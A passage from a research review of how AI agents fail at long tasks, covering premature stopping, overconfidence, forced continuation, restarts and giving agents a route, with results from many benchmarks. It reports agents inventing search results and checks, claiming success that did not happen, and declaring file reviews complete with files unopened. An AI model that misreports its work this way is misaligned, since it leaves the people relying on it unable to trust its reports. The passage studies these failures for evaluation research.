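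*OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), by XLANG Lab and collaborators, gives some further evidence because it varied the step limit. Its 108 tasks on a simulated desktop take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. GPT-5.5 completed about 14% of them whether the limit was 150, 300 or 500 steps, so the limit evidently did not hold it back. But with 500 steps available, it used only 95 on average. As in the similar test of Claude Sonnet 4.5, raising the limit did not make the agent work longer.

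Comparing models shows more clearly that long runs are not enough. When each could take one action per step, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 18.5% of the tasks in an average of 190 steps, Opus 4.7 completed 13.9% in 318, and MiniMax M3 completed 4.6% in 327. Models also did much worse on tasks that take people longer. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed between 20% and 24% of tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, but no model in that comparison completed any that take more than 163 minutes.

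### Planning faults, lost state and failed recovery

These success rates do not show which ability was missing. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) introduced HORIZON, a set of tasks that they lengthened in stages by adding necessary steps or combining smaller tasks. They tested agents on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots, and sorted the failures into seven categories.

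Their database examples illustrate the main differences. An agent that deletes a backup before it has finished moving the data shows a planning fault. One that was told never to touch the payments tables but later proposes deleting an index on them has lost track of a constraint. A third forgets to exclude deleted records from an early table and bases all its later analysis on that table, so a small, uncorrected mistake spreads.

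Success in HORIZON often held up fairly well at first and then dropped sharply. If each step had the same independent chance p of success, the success rate over N steps would be p^N, which falls fastest at the start and so would not produce this pattern. The drop might reflect a growing load on planning and memory, but it might also occur because one added stage can contain several steps. The researchers conclude that planning and memory failures dominate long tasks, but memory limits, forgotten constraints and false assumptions together made up only 27.5% of the failures.

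A language model assigned the causes of failure in HORIZON, and the checks on its labels were small. On 40 failed runs, two experts agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.61, while the model agreed with one human annotator at a kappa of 0.84. The higher figure may mean that the model matched one person's way of applying the categories, which another expert could reasonably dispute.

Lost state is more prominent in *OSWORLD 2.0*. In one task, the agent processes purchase orders while new chat messages change the budget and the approved vendors. Claude Opus 4.7 kept the spreadsheet in the required form but missed one approval, and GPT-5.5 overwrote a protected row. *OSWORLD 2.0* also labels whether an agent handled each kind of difficulty, failed because of it or never properly faced it. Agents did worst when they had to infer unstated facts, keep track of many items, resolve conflicting information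 or notice changes during the task.

The same analysis found that agents devoted less than 7% of their activity to recovering from errors and repairing them. They may have failed to notice their mistakes, or noticed them and moved on. The team treats its profiles of agent behaviour as descriptive only, because they come from one run per model and do not separate an agent's working style from its ability.

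The dependability study by Wang and colleagues at Villanova University, which found the content-filter crashes, also traced 95 failed runs back to the first fault that led to the failure. That fault typically occurred 18% of the way through the run. In 42% of these runs it was a wrong decision made with adequate information, and in 26% an agent had made something up, such as a search result or a check it never performed.

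In 68 of the runs, the record contained evidence of the error before the final failure. Agents acted on this evidence in only seven. In 41 runs they never mentioned it, and in 19 they acknowledged it and carried on. One agent noted that some gyms' distances were "simulated" but still reported those gyms as verified.

Agents tried to respond to a problem in 34 runs, usually by retrying or making a new plan, but never fully removed the fault. This makes agents look worse at recovery than they are, because the sample contains only failed runs. If an agent had repaired the fault, the run would probably have succeeded and been left out. Among successful coding runs, which such a sample excludes, 71% included a recovery.

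Claude assigned these labels, with one copy reading each run, and the researchers don't report how well its labels agree with those of human annotators using the same scheme. They did compare the origins Claude chose with existing human labels for the decisive mistake. Claude's choice was within one step of the human label in 59% of the comparable runs, but in only 45% of the longer, hand-built ones. Some disagreement is expected because the first fault may not be the decisive mistake.

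In the study, Claude also judged that returning the agent to its state just before the fault would have been enough to save 35 of the 95 runs. In 56 others, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or the rule for stopping, so the restored agent would have repeated it. If that is right, giving most of these agents another chance to continue would not have helped, but nobody reran them to check.

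## The case that knowing when to stop is itself a skill

The two views so far separate an agent's willingness to continue from its skill at the work. A third view is that deciding when to stop is part of the skill. On this view, an agent stops based on its estimate of how much work remains and how likely it is to succeed. If it stops too early because that estimate is wrong, the cause is poor judgment, even though it looks like timidity.

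### A rule for stopping

An agent should keep working as long as

p × V > C

where p is the amount by which further work would raise the chance of success, V is the value of success, and C is the cost of the further work. Models need not calculate anything like this for the rule to be useful, because it shows which errors can lead to a bad stop.

In the pipeline task, suppose two agents have each repaired two faults by action 60. Correct totals are worth 100 to the company and the remaining work would cost 20 in the same units, so continuing is worthwhile if p, the chance of finding the last fault, is above 20%. The true chance is 60%. Agent A estimates it correctly and continues. Agent B has the same costs and values success just as much, but it estimates the chance at 10%. It therefore expects a gain of only 10 for a cost of 20, so it quits.

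B's failure is dispositional by the test in the first section, because B would probably have succeeded had it kept working. On the third view, the failure is still dispositional, but its cause is B's poor forecast. Telling B never to give up would have made this run succeed, but it would also keep B working on hopeless tasks. A better forecast would help in both cases. B could have improved its forecast with little effort, for example by using two actions to search for duplicate sales before deciding.

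The rule also covers false finishes. Suppose B had instead been 95% sure that the totals were already right. Further work could then add at most 5 percentage points, less than the 20 needed to justify it. An agent will therefore stop too soon if it is overconfident in its finished work, and go on too long if it overestimates how much more work would help.

Some bad stops still come from disposition. Agent C correctly estimates a 60% chance but quits because it acts as if the remaining work cost 70. Risk aversion can have the same effect, because an agent that gives a possible loss more weight than an equal gain may refuse a gamble that is favorable on average. A more accurate forecast would not change either decision.

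### How well agents predict their own success

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 programming tasks. A second copy of the same model reviewed each solution and estimated the chance that it was correct. Gemini 3 Pro's average estimate was 77%, but only 22% of its solutions were correct. The figures were 73% and 35% for GPT-5.2-Codex, and 61% and 27% for Claude Opus 4.5. An agent with estimates like these would have little reason to check its work again.

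Estimates made partway through a run were less optimistic. For Claude Opus 4.5, the average estimated chance of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, below the model's real success rate. It fell about as far in runs that succeeded as in runs that failed, so an agent acting on these estimates would have abandoned good runs along with bad ones. An agent could therefore seem timid because it forecasts badly. But the second copy only gave estimates and could not end the run, and its prompt told it to look for signs of confusion, which may have encouraged doubt.

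When the model doing the task gives the estimate, its confidence can move the other way. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models for a forecast after every action on a similar set of programming tasks. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Models trained to reason at length did no better than the others.

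Newer models are still overconfident on much longer work. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) gave fourteen models 26 engineering tasks with time limits of 4 to 18 hours. Agents could test their work on sample cases, but the final score came from hidden ones. All fourteen models overestimated their hidden scores, by 21 points on average. They were much better at comparing their own versions, and the one they submitted scored on average less than 2 points below their best. But deciding when to stop depends on knowing whether a version is good enough, which these agents misjudged.

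Cole and colleagues gave finished runs on two tasks an extra hour and told some of the agents to test every change against the sample cases. Those agents kept their original work more often than the others but scored no better. Their checks resembled the cases they already had, so they revealed little about new ones.

Agents also misjudge how long their work will take. In *AgentTime* (2026), three recent models forecast how long they would take on 222 tasks and then did them without a time limit. Between 63% and 83% of the forecasts were too high, depending on the model. Under the stopping rule, an agent that overestimates the remaining work has a reason to quit too soon, although the experiment did not test whether this caused any agent to quit.

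Cole and colleagues report a result that is hard to explain by the model's estimate of the work alone. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 14 points higher on an aircraft design task when told it had eight hours instead of four, yet 38 of its 48 eight-hour runs finished within four hours. When told it had four, it often stopped after about an hour. The task needed the same work either way, so the model seems to have paced itself by the stated limit, which is more like a habit than a wrong estimate.

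General ability does not guarantee good judgment about when not to act. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tested 17 models on paired versions of tasks, one in which the model should act and one in which it should refrain. The models were right 81% of the time when they should have acted, but only 59% of the time when they should have refrained.

Training can improve an agent's forecasts of its own success, at least in a small model. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained a model with 7 billion parameters to state its chance of success, c, at every step. The training reward included the term 1 − (c − Y)², where Y is 1 if the run eventually succeeds and 0 if it fails. On average this term is highest when c equals the true probability of success, so overconfidence and excessive doubt both lower it. On simulated household tasks, the typical gap between stated confidence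 and actual success fell from 42 percentage points to less than 12. However, the model mainly learned which tasks it would fail. It was much worse at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task, which an agent needs to do when deciding whether to abandon a run.

### When agents report success that did not happen

If agents overrate finished work, many failed runs should end with a claim of success. Advani (*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, 2026) calls this "false success" and defines it as a mismatch between the agent's claim that the task is complete and the state of the environment. For example, an airline agent may announce a refund that is not in the database.

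Advani studied runs from customer-service tests and from AppWorld, where agents operate simulated personal apps. In the customer-service tests, a program labeled failed runs by the wording of the agent's last message, and its labels matched a human reader's in 91.5% of a sample of 200. In AppWorld, the agent recorded "success" or "fail" in a database, so the labels did not depend on wording.

| Domain | Failed runs | False success | Admitted failure | Unclear |
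|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline service | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail service | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom support | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |
| AppWorld | 1,879 | 76% | 24% | – |

The telecom figure may be so low because the simulated customer can check the result independently, whereas in the airline and retail tests only the agent can change the records. Advani treats this as a hypothesis, since only one domain works this way. The AppWorld figure comes from older models and excludes runs in which the agent recorded no result and two agent designs that always reported success. Within AppWorld, false success was most common in music and note-taking tasks, which mostly involve reading information, and least common in shopping, where a missing order is harder to overlook.

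These percentages don't measure how often agents stopped early, because the false successes include completed jobs with wrong results and the admitted failures include pauses for permission. The number of actions is a better clue to early stopping. On the easiest AppWorld tasks, runs with a false success averaged 23 calls to the apps, compared with 37 for admitted failures, so many of these agents probably stopped too soon. On the hardest tasks, runs with a false success averaged more calls than admitted failures, 51 compared with 34, so those agents had worked longer and still misjudged the result.

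An agent can also make a false claim without having made a false estimate. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to review sets of files small enough to fit in their context windows. In 68% of runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. In 53% of these incomplete runs, it explicitly claimed that the review was complete, and in another 27% it did not mention the gap. The agent had the information it needed, because its own record showed which files it had opened. Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may reward the appearance of completion, though they did not test this. If they are right, many false claims of completion are trained habits that better forecasting would not remove.

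Other cases look more like honest misjudgments. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that passed 225 tests, uploaded its changes and reported "Done". But it had uploaded them to the main project, and the request it was meant to update used a separate copy. Every check it had run supported its claim, but none checked whether the changes had gone to the right place.

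### Whether agents act on their estimates

The third view also depends on models using their estimates of success to make decisions. Barkan and colleagues tested this by offering models nine programming contracts in turn. A model could decline each contract or accept it, earning $1 for a correct solution and losing $1 for a wrong one. It gave its estimated chance of success and its decision in the same reply. Each model mostly accepted contracts when its estimate was above a fairly steady threshold, so its decisions made sense given its estimates. But the estimates were too high, which led to poor choices.

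All the models were also averse to risk, which sometimes helped. After some failures, Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted only about half the contracts, which was the right share, although its stated confidence had fallen much less. Its caution partly made up for its overconfidence, so making such a model bolder without improving its forecasts would have lost money.

A later experiment found that agents often keep using a tool they judge useless. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave agents a search tool that sometimes returned only irrelevant text. When asked separately, the agents called a failing tool's results useless at least 97% of the time. Yet after five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents gave an answer on at most 7% of questions. Most kept searching until the budget ran out. When the harness forced Claude Haiku 4.5 to answer at that point,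 it was right on 114 of 284 questions, only one of which it had answered when left alone.

The agents' forecasts did not explain this. Llama-3.1-8B answered at only 32 of the 595 points where its own estimates favoured answering. The contracts may have produced more consistent behaviour because the models had to state a probability beside each decision. But Zhang and colleagues also showed some agents a running count of their useless results, and that did not make them base their stopping on the evidence. Most of the models they tested were small, and the newest, Claude Sonnet 5, partly followed the evidence without help. Still, judging correctly is evidently not enough to make an agent stop at the right time.

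### Giving the judgment to another agent

A harness can take the decision about whether work is finished away from the agent that did the work. In its account of long programming jobs, Anthropic reports that agents confidently praise their own work even when a person can see that it is mediocre. An Anthropic engineer added a separate evaluator, also a Claude model, which clicked through the running application as a user would. If the work fell short on any criterion, the evaluator sent it back with specific complaints.

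At first, the evaluator found real problems and then produced reasons to approve the work anyway. The engineer had to revise its instructions several times, but found this much easier than making the builder critical of its own work. In one comparison, a single agent built a game maker whose games did not respond to the controls, while the full harness produced a playable game at more than twenty times the cost. The harness also had a separate planner, so the improvement cannot be attributed to the evaluator alone.

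With the more capable Opus 4.6, the evaluator still caught omissions, such as a recording button that didn't record. But on tasks the builder could already handle reliably, the evaluator only added cost. In *Good Judgment, Bad Advice*, Vats (2026) found much the same when a cheap decision model advised an agent running Claude Sonnet 5.5 on whether to finish, check its work or change approach. On 21 command-line tasks, most of them easy, the success rate stayed at 73% while the cost rose by 19%.

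The adviser had little to correct, because 87% of the agent's attempts to finish were right. The agent failed 17 times without an adviser, but 10 of those runs hit a time or spending limit, so at most seven could have failed because the agent wrongly declared the task finished. The adviser also saw only a summary of the run, whereas Anthropic's evaluator could gather new evidence by using the application. A second opinion seems most useful when the task is near the limit of the agent's ability and whoever gives the opinion can find something the agent missed.

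### Whether persistence is part of ability

The AI safety researcher Nate Soares makes a stronger claim in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (So8res, 2023). He argues that persistence and long-task ability cannot be separated, calling them "two sides of the same coin". Long tasks in the real world bring surprises that no plan anticipates, so to succeed, a system has to keep finding new ways to reach the same target. A system that switches targets at every obstacle will rarely reach the original one. Soares calls this steady return to a target "wanting" in a behaviourist sense, without making any claim about what happens inside the system.

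On this account, it makes little sense to ask how well an agent would do with the same skill and more persistence, because finding another route after a setback takes both. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* starts from a weaker view, treating persistence as one of several abilities that long tasks depend on. It reports that scores on a simple test of adaptability correlated with scores on a programming benchmark at r = 0.95. This does not show that the abilities are inseparable, because the correlation could arise from more capable models doing better on most tests.

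The main reply is that persistence can come from outside the model. A harness can store the goal, prompt the model for the next useful action after every result, and keep the run going until a check passes. The model then only has to choose one action at a time. Soares could respond that the model and harness together "want" the result, which fits his definition. But the developer can change the goal or the stopping rule without changing the model, so persistence doesn't have to be a trait of the model.

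The reply works better for continuing than for finding a new route. In the pipeline task, a harness could send the agent back to work whenever its totals differ from the bank's. That would stop it from wrongly declaring the task finished after two repairs. An agent that could trace the duplicate sales would probably succeed, while one that could not would keep trying until action 200.

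## What happens when an agent is made to keep working

The most direct way to test whether stopping causes failure is to prevent the agent from stopping. If the harness sends the agent back to work every time it tries to finish, any rise in the success rate comes from work it would otherwise have left undone.

The three views predict different results. If disposition causes the failures, success should rise sharply, and most for the models that stop earliest. In the invented example of 100 pipeline runs, the success rate would climb from 30% towards 75%. If competence is the cause, the early stops should become timeouts and the rate should stay near 30%. If agents stop at the wrong time because they misjudge their progress, making them continue should rescue some runs, waste the budget on others and occasionally spoil work that was already correct. In that case, telling an agent how much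 of the task it has finished should help more than forbidding it to stop.

### PaperBench

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports an early experiment of this kind, run at OpenAI. Agents had to replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch by writing the code, running the experiments and reproducing the results. A language model graded each attempt against a detailed marking scheme developed with one of the paper's authors. The score is the weighted share of the scheme's requirements that the agent met. The tested models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are weak evidence of what agents can do now.

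In the main setup, agents had up to 12 hours and a tool for ending the task. All models except Claude 3.5 Sonnet frequently ended the task early, saying either that the replication was complete or that they had hit a problem they couldn't solve. Many wrongly claimed that the instructions asked for only a partial replication. A second version, IterativeAgent, had no tool for ending the task and ran until the time was up.

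| Model | Score when free to stop | Score when unable to stop | Credit for written code | Credit for experiments that ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 2.6% | 8.5% | 5.1% → 16.4% | 0.6% → 0.6% |
| o1 | 13.2% | 24.4% | 19.5% → 43.3% | 5.7% → 4.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.0% | 16.1% | 35.4% → 27.5% | 1.8% → 1.1% |

The gain for o1 is solid, since its average score rose on each of the 20 papers. More than a third of o3-mini's gain came from one paper, where its score rose from 2% to 46%, so that gain is less reliable.

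Nearly all the extra points the two OpenAI models earned came from written code, so their gains support the dispositional view less than they first seem to. The marking scheme gives separate credit for code that looks correct, for experiments that run and for results that match the paper. When o1 could not stop, its credit for code more than doubled, but its credit for working experiments did not rise and its credit for matching results stayed at zero. On a task that counts only complete success, such as the pipeline repair, producing more of the parts without getting them to work together might have earned nothing.

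The experiment also made two changes at once, because IterativeAgent both removed the tool and instructed the model at every turn to take only the next step. Starace and colleagues found that this instruction made early finishes much less likely, but it may also have improved the work. Models like o1 tended to attempt the whole task in one very long message, so taking smaller steps could have helped o1 even in the same amount of time.

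Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score fell five points, probably mostly because of the new prompt. The model seldom stopped early, so losing the tool should have made little difference. The researchers suspect that Claude would have beaten o1 if they had kept the old prompt and only prevented early endings, but they did not test this.

With 36 hours instead of 12, o1 scored 26.0%, a gain of 1.6 points. On four papers where its work was graded at intervals, its score mostly levelled off after the first hour. This suggests that o1's gain over the original setup came from extra work near the start, or from the prompt, rather than from long persistence. Machine learning PhDs and PhD students started more slowly on the same papers and overtook o1 after about 24 hours. On three of the papers, the best of three human attempts scored 41.4% after 48 hours, compared with 26.6% for o1, although using the best attempt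 somewhat overstates human performance.

Wijk and colleagues reported the same pattern in 2024 with RE-Bench, a set of seven open-ended research engineering tasks. Agents were ahead of human experts at first but fell behind when both had more time. On most of the tasks, the agents could measure how good their current solution was, so a lack of feedback can't fully explain why more time helped them less than it helped the experts.

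### A gate on finishing

*Push Your Agent* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) came closer to changing only the agent's freedom to stop. In 36 tasks, an agent had to search the files of three software projects and submit 10, 25, 50 or 100 different items that met some criterion. Each item was fairly easy to find, so the difficulty was in continuing until it had submitted enough. A program checked every submission.

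The study compared three versions of the controller, the part of the harness that carries out the model's actions. The standard version let the agent stop at any time. The second added a gate that kept the run going until the checker had accepted enough items. The third had the gate and also tracked progress. It filtered out items the agent had already submitted, and when the agent repeated a search, it moved on to the next page of results. All three used the same tasks, step budgets and checker.

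Each controller had 216 runs across three GPT models and two harnesses. Agents completed 43 tasks (20%) with the standard controller, 55 (25%) with the gate, and 157 (73%) with the gate and the progress record. Forced continuation alone helped only a little. GPT-5.4 gained most from the gate, going from 11 to 17 completed tasks out of 36 in one harness. For GPT-4.1 in the other harness, the gate raised success by 8 percentage points, but the uncertainty interval ranged from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 22.

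Duplicates partly explain the disappointing result. With or without the gate, almost nine in ten of the items GPT-4.1-mini sent to the checker were ones it had already submitted, so when the harness kept it working, it mostly submitted more duplicates.

The second set of tasks gave agents a backlog of small data checks and repairs. No agent finished its backlog in 144 runs with the standard controller or 144 with the gate. In one harness, GPT-5.4 stopped early in 46% of its standard runs and ran out of steps in the rest. With the gate, it ran out of steps every time, and it completed no items under either controller. The extra work helped GPT-4.1, whose average rose from 0.9 accepted items to 2.4, but it never reached the target.

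GPT-5.4 could evidently do the work, since it finished 46% of the same backlogs in Letta, a harness with its own memory system and no gate. In the plainer harnesses, it got stuck in unproductive loops, which the gate prolonged.

### Will or memory?

A progress record could keep an agent going by showing that work remains, or it could help the agent choose a useful next action by showing what it has already done. The gate already provides the first benefit, because each time it blocks the agent from ending a run, it displays a message that the target has not been met. Most of the record's benefit must therefore come from something else, probably from helping the agent remember what it has done.

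Cai and colleagues tested the parts of the record in an ablation with GPT-4.1. The gate alone had a success rate of 39%, and adding the duplicate filter did not raise it. Remembering which search pages the agent had seen raised the rate to 44%, with or without the duplicate filter. It reached 72% only when the controller also kept a buffer of candidates from earlier searches and used them for submissions. With the buffer, the controller was doing part of the task, so the full gain overstates what better memory would do for the model.

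General-purpose memory gave similar results without that complication. With either of two memory systems and no gate, GPT-5.4 completed 72% of the search tasks, about as many as with the full progress record. Every remaining failure with memory alone was an early stop. With the record and the gate, GPT-5.4 completed 78% in the harness where the researchers classified the failures, and it ran out of budget on all the rest. Perhaps most of the runs that stopped early would have failed anyway, but the systems differ in too many ways to be sure. Weaker models gained less from memory, and GPT-4.1-mini completed at most two of the 36 tasks with it.

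Success also fell as the target grew. Agents with the standard controller or the gate often found 10 items, but many never completed a task that required 50 or 100. Two commercial coding agents, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.4, each completed seven of nine tasks with 50 items but only three of nine with 100. Adding instructions to keep a checklist of accepted items and the number remaining did not change these counts. In the controlled runs, the step budget may explain part of the decline, because it allowed three steps per item for the smallest targets and only 1.8 for the largest.

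### Larger budgets for newer agents

Forcing agents to continue has brought clearer gains on harder tasks. *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (Kang, Gwon and Park, 2026) tested two open models on a software-security benchmark that awards up to 16 milestones per task. Each run could last up to 2,000 turns, but when the models were free to stop, DeepSeek-V4-Flash ended 97% of its runs itself and MiMo-V2.6-Pro ended 93%. When the harness instead answered each stop with a fixed message asking for more work, the average number of milestones rose from 3.1 to 4.9 for DeepSeek and from 3.0 to 5.4 for MiMo.

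The harness in the second condition also summarized the history when the context was nearly full. This probably had little effect on the comparison, because only one of the 246 runs in the first condition ended at the context limit. These models had been leaving achievable work undone.

However, the gains soon shrank. DeepSeek gained an average of 1.57 milestones between turns 101 and 200 but only 0.04 between turns 501 and 600. By then, 42% of its turns were attempts to stop. Once a model had tried to stop at least four times in 20 responses, it almost never reached another milestone before the harness next summarized its context or the run ended.

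In the same runs, agents often declared in their summaries that a milestone was impossible. DeepSeek later reached 11% of the milestones it had written off, and MiMo reached 14%. Most of these judgments held up, at least within the budget, but an agent that acted on the wrong ones would have given up too soon. Agents also stopped again sooner after a summary that called a milestone impossible. When Kang and colleagues had the harness clear the context after repeated stops and record these judgments as unproven, both models reached further milestones.

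Forced continuation was expensive. On the easier half of the tasks, a DeepSeek run cost $3.36 with it and $0.21 without, so the same money would have paid for 16 ordinary attempts. The study pooled only three ordinary attempts, which together reached 25% of the milestones, compared with 22% for a single attempt and 37% for a single continued run. The separate attempts seem to have repeated much of the same work, which makes it less likely that 16 of them would have matched one continued run.

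Much longer runs show that an agent can stop working even when it cannot end the run. *Stateless Language Agents* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested research harnesses with budgets of up to a billion tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes). In one run, agents tried to speed up a program for graphics chips and made their last improvement at 231 million tokens. After that, despite prompts to continue, they repeatedly declared their solutions optimal, and 98% of the final 1,500 sessions contained no tool call. The harness also restarted the agents, but it resumed the conversations in which they had already decided they were done.

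The study's own harness started every agent in a fresh context with a specific assignment, and it got the best final result on every task. On four large programming tasks, it trailed the strongest rival after a quarter of the budget but finished ahead. Comparing harnesses at one budget can therefore give the wrong ranking for another.

Asking an agent once to reconsider may achieve nothing. In one task from *SkillHorizon* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol completed 11 of 81 required pages and submitted its answer after 172 of the 1,715 tool calls it was allowed. When the harness asked it in neutral words to confirm, it submitted again without doing more work. But on 50 finance tasks, the same model succeeded 18% of the time in that kind of harness and 84% of the time in another. The second harness differed in its tools, its connection to the model and its handling of context, so it is unclear which difference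 mattered. Still, since the model completed 84% of the tasks in the second harness, most of its failures in the first were not due to a lack of skill.

### Continuing or starting again

If an agent has stopped making progress, the rest of the budget could go to a new attempt. *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (Tan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) has the closest comparison of these two options. It took agents whose scores had levelled off on a programming contest problem and allowed 30 more tries at improving each solution. Either the same agent continued its session, or a new agent started with only the best solution so far and none of the earlier context.

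| Setup | Gain from continuing | Gain from a fresh session |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 1.6% | 4.5% |
| Four separate agents | 1.9% | 7.0% |
| Four agents sharing solutions | 1.4% | 9.2% |

The fresh sessions also cost just over half as much, because their histories were shorter. Each setup was repeated only three times and the results varied widely, so the exact size of the gains is uncertain, but fresh sessions did better in all three setups.

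In the long sessions, agents became timid. Their typical edit changed 6 lines of code, compared with 40 for a fresh agent. On another task, where the aim was to make a program run in as few processor cycles as possible, single agents ended 532 of 763 turns without proposing anything new, and in 531 of those they declared that they had reached a plateau. One agent said at 1,710 cycles that it had reached the practical limit, but it later got down to 1,644, and a team that periodically started afresh reached 1,077.

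These results are hard to classify as simply unwillingness or inability. The model was able to make further progress, since a new copy did so with no new skill and less information, and in that sense the failure was one of disposition. But telling the old copy to continue in the same session did not produce that progress.

Fresh attempts also do well when they have to share one agent's budget. In the same study, four separate agents with a quarter of the money each beat a single agent on three of four tasks. On the contest problem, their best solution scored 21% higher on average. But splitting the budget too finely can hurt. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) divided 100 million tokens among sessions of intermediate length, ending each one when continuing it would gain no more than independent attempts. This scored 264 Elo points higher than one long session and 355 points higher than ten short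 ones. (Elo is a rating based on pairwise comparisons, and on the usual scale a 264-point lead means winning about 82% of them.) The best human contestants in similar competitions did not slow down as the agents did, which is similar to the comparison in RE-Bench.

Restarting may also throw away good work. Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, compared continuing and restarting with a third option, returning the agent to an earlier point in the run. The harness restores the files and conversation from that point, then adds a note on what went wrong afterwards. On the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.0, agents succeeded 79% of the time when they continued, 71% when they restarted and 83% when they could rewind. On the study's own engineering tasks, restarting was better than continuing, and rewinding was again the best.

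One task shows why. The agent had to repair a software library and leave six deliberately damaged test files unchanged. The agent that could only continue repaired the library but then accidentally overwrote the six files, and it could not recreate their exact contents however long it worked. The restarting agent got the files back each time but lost its repairs, and it failed in 26 attempts. The third agent also overwrote the files, but it went back to just before the mistake and finished the task.

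Zhuang and colleagues also took 50 runs in which GPT-5.4 had failed the same check five times in a row. Asking the agent to try a different approach and letting it continue from where it was rescued 8% of these runs, while rewinding to an earlier point rescued 30%. More work from the same position therefore rarely helps runs this badly stuck, even though the same model can sometimes succeed from an earlier one.

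Starting a task afresh puts an agent at a greater disadvantage when time is short. In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026) gave five agents series of related machine-learning tasks, usually with 30 minutes for each. After a quarter of the time, agents that kept their session from one task to the next led those that started afresh by an average of 24 points on a 100-point scale. By the deadline, the lead had shrunk to 1.2 points. Keeping the history mainly saved the agents time at the start.

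### What a clean test would need

None of these experiments isolates the effect of stopping on ordinary long tasks. PaperBench also changed the prompt, agents learned from the gate that their work was incomplete, and the forced runs on the security benchmark weren't compared with runs that spent the same money another way. A better test could use the pipeline task as follows.

Both groups of agents would get the same model, tools, prompt and budget of 200 actions. In one group, the run would end when the agent stops. In the other, the harness would respond to a stop with a message that budget remains, without indicating whether the totals are right. Researchers would also need to count the turns in which the agent does no work, since an agent that declares itself finished 100 times has not continued working.

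The harness would save the work when the agent first tried to stop and at regular intervals afterwards, and a grader would score every saved version without the agent seeing. Comparing the scores within each forced run would show whether the extra work repaired the pipeline, changed nothing or broke a correct repair, and whether any gain came in the first 20 extra actions or the last 20.

A control group would spend the same budget on fresh attempts. Whenever an agent stopped, a new copy would start from the original files with the remaining budget. The agent, not the grader, should choose which attempt to submit, because the grader would be using knowledge of the right answer that agents don't have in real use.

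Suppose 30 of 100 runs are correct at the first stop. If 60 are correct after forced continuation and 35 after fresh attempts, the agents were abandoning work they could have finished. If both figures are about 60, the agents needed a larger budget more than persistence. If forced continuation leaves the figure at 30 but fresh attempts raise it to 60, the agents were able to do the task but had got stuck in a position they couldn't recover from.

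## What happens when an agent is given the route

Forcing an agent to continue makes it work longer but doesn't change what it knows. The opposite experiment gives the agent the steps a competent planner would have worked out and leaves it free to stop. If agents stop early out of habit, many should still stop partway through those steps, but if they stop because they can't tell what to do next, most should finish.

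### Forty-seven patient-advocacy cases

The clearest experiment of this kind comes from *BABA-Bench*, a set of 47 simulated cases based on real ones. In each case, the agent acts as a patient advocate, helping someone obtain care that a clinician has recommended by dealing with insurers, clinics, suppliers and charities. The agent starts with a short brief and very few contacts. It has to find out everything else by asking, and it often learns from one answer whom to call next. It can take up to 150 actions and can end the case at any time. After each action, the harness updates a file listing the facts found, the people the agent can reach and the actions left, so the test depends little on memory.

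In one case, a woman's walker has broken beyond repair. The agent must find her prescriber, the insurer's rules for replacements and a supplier the insurer covers. It must also get a letter from the repair shop, get her separate consent to deal with each of several parties, and make sure the new walker reaches her home. A program with access to the whole simulation found a route through this case in 27 operations, such as requests, forms and waits. Every case has at least one route through it, and the routes the program found have a median length of 16 operations.

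A run earns a "strict pass" if the agent reaches every required outcome, has permission for each protected step, uses only facts it has confirmed with their source, and takes no prohibited action. The simulation checks all four conditions by fixed rules.

Fourteen models attempted every case three times, for a total of 1,974 runs. They reached all the required outcomes in 921 runs and earned a strict pass in 667. In 71% of the 1,053 incomplete runs, the agent called "finish" too soon. Only 219 of the incomplete runs used all 150 actions. Agents had at least started the work in 97% of the early finishes, even though these look like quitting.

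The unfinished work suggests another explanation, that most of these agents had not yet found out everything they needed to know. Of the 834 incomplete runs that ended before the action limit, 688 still lacked a required fact, document or confirmation. In the other 146, the agent only had actions left to take, such as placing an order.

### What the route changed

The researchers made three separate changes to the test for two of the models, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Muse Spark 1.2. One put a verified route in the opening prompt, listing the operations, the evidence each one needs and the necessary waits. Another lowered the model's reasoning setting. The third removed obstacles such as unanswered calls, delays, deadlines and misleading contacts.

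| Setting | Gemini: all outcomes | Gemini: strict pass | Muse Spark: all outcomes | Muse Spark: strict pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 38.3% | 29.8% | 52.5% | 44.0% |
| Verified route | 97.2% | 91.5% | 97.9% | 97.2% |
| Less reasoning | 25.5% | 10.6% | 44.0% | 17.0% |
| No obstacles | 30.5% | 22.0% | 54.6% | 32.6% |

Gemini's result is the more telling of the two because all 87 of its incomplete standard runs ended before the action limit. With the route, only 4 of its 141 runs were incomplete. The route also helped Muse Spark, which had used all 150 actions in a third of its standard runs. Its incomplete runs fell from 67 to 3. In the walker case, none of the 42 standard runs by the fourteen models reached every outcome. With the route, Muse Spark earned a strict pass on all 47 cases in one of its three rounds, so it must have solved the walker case too.

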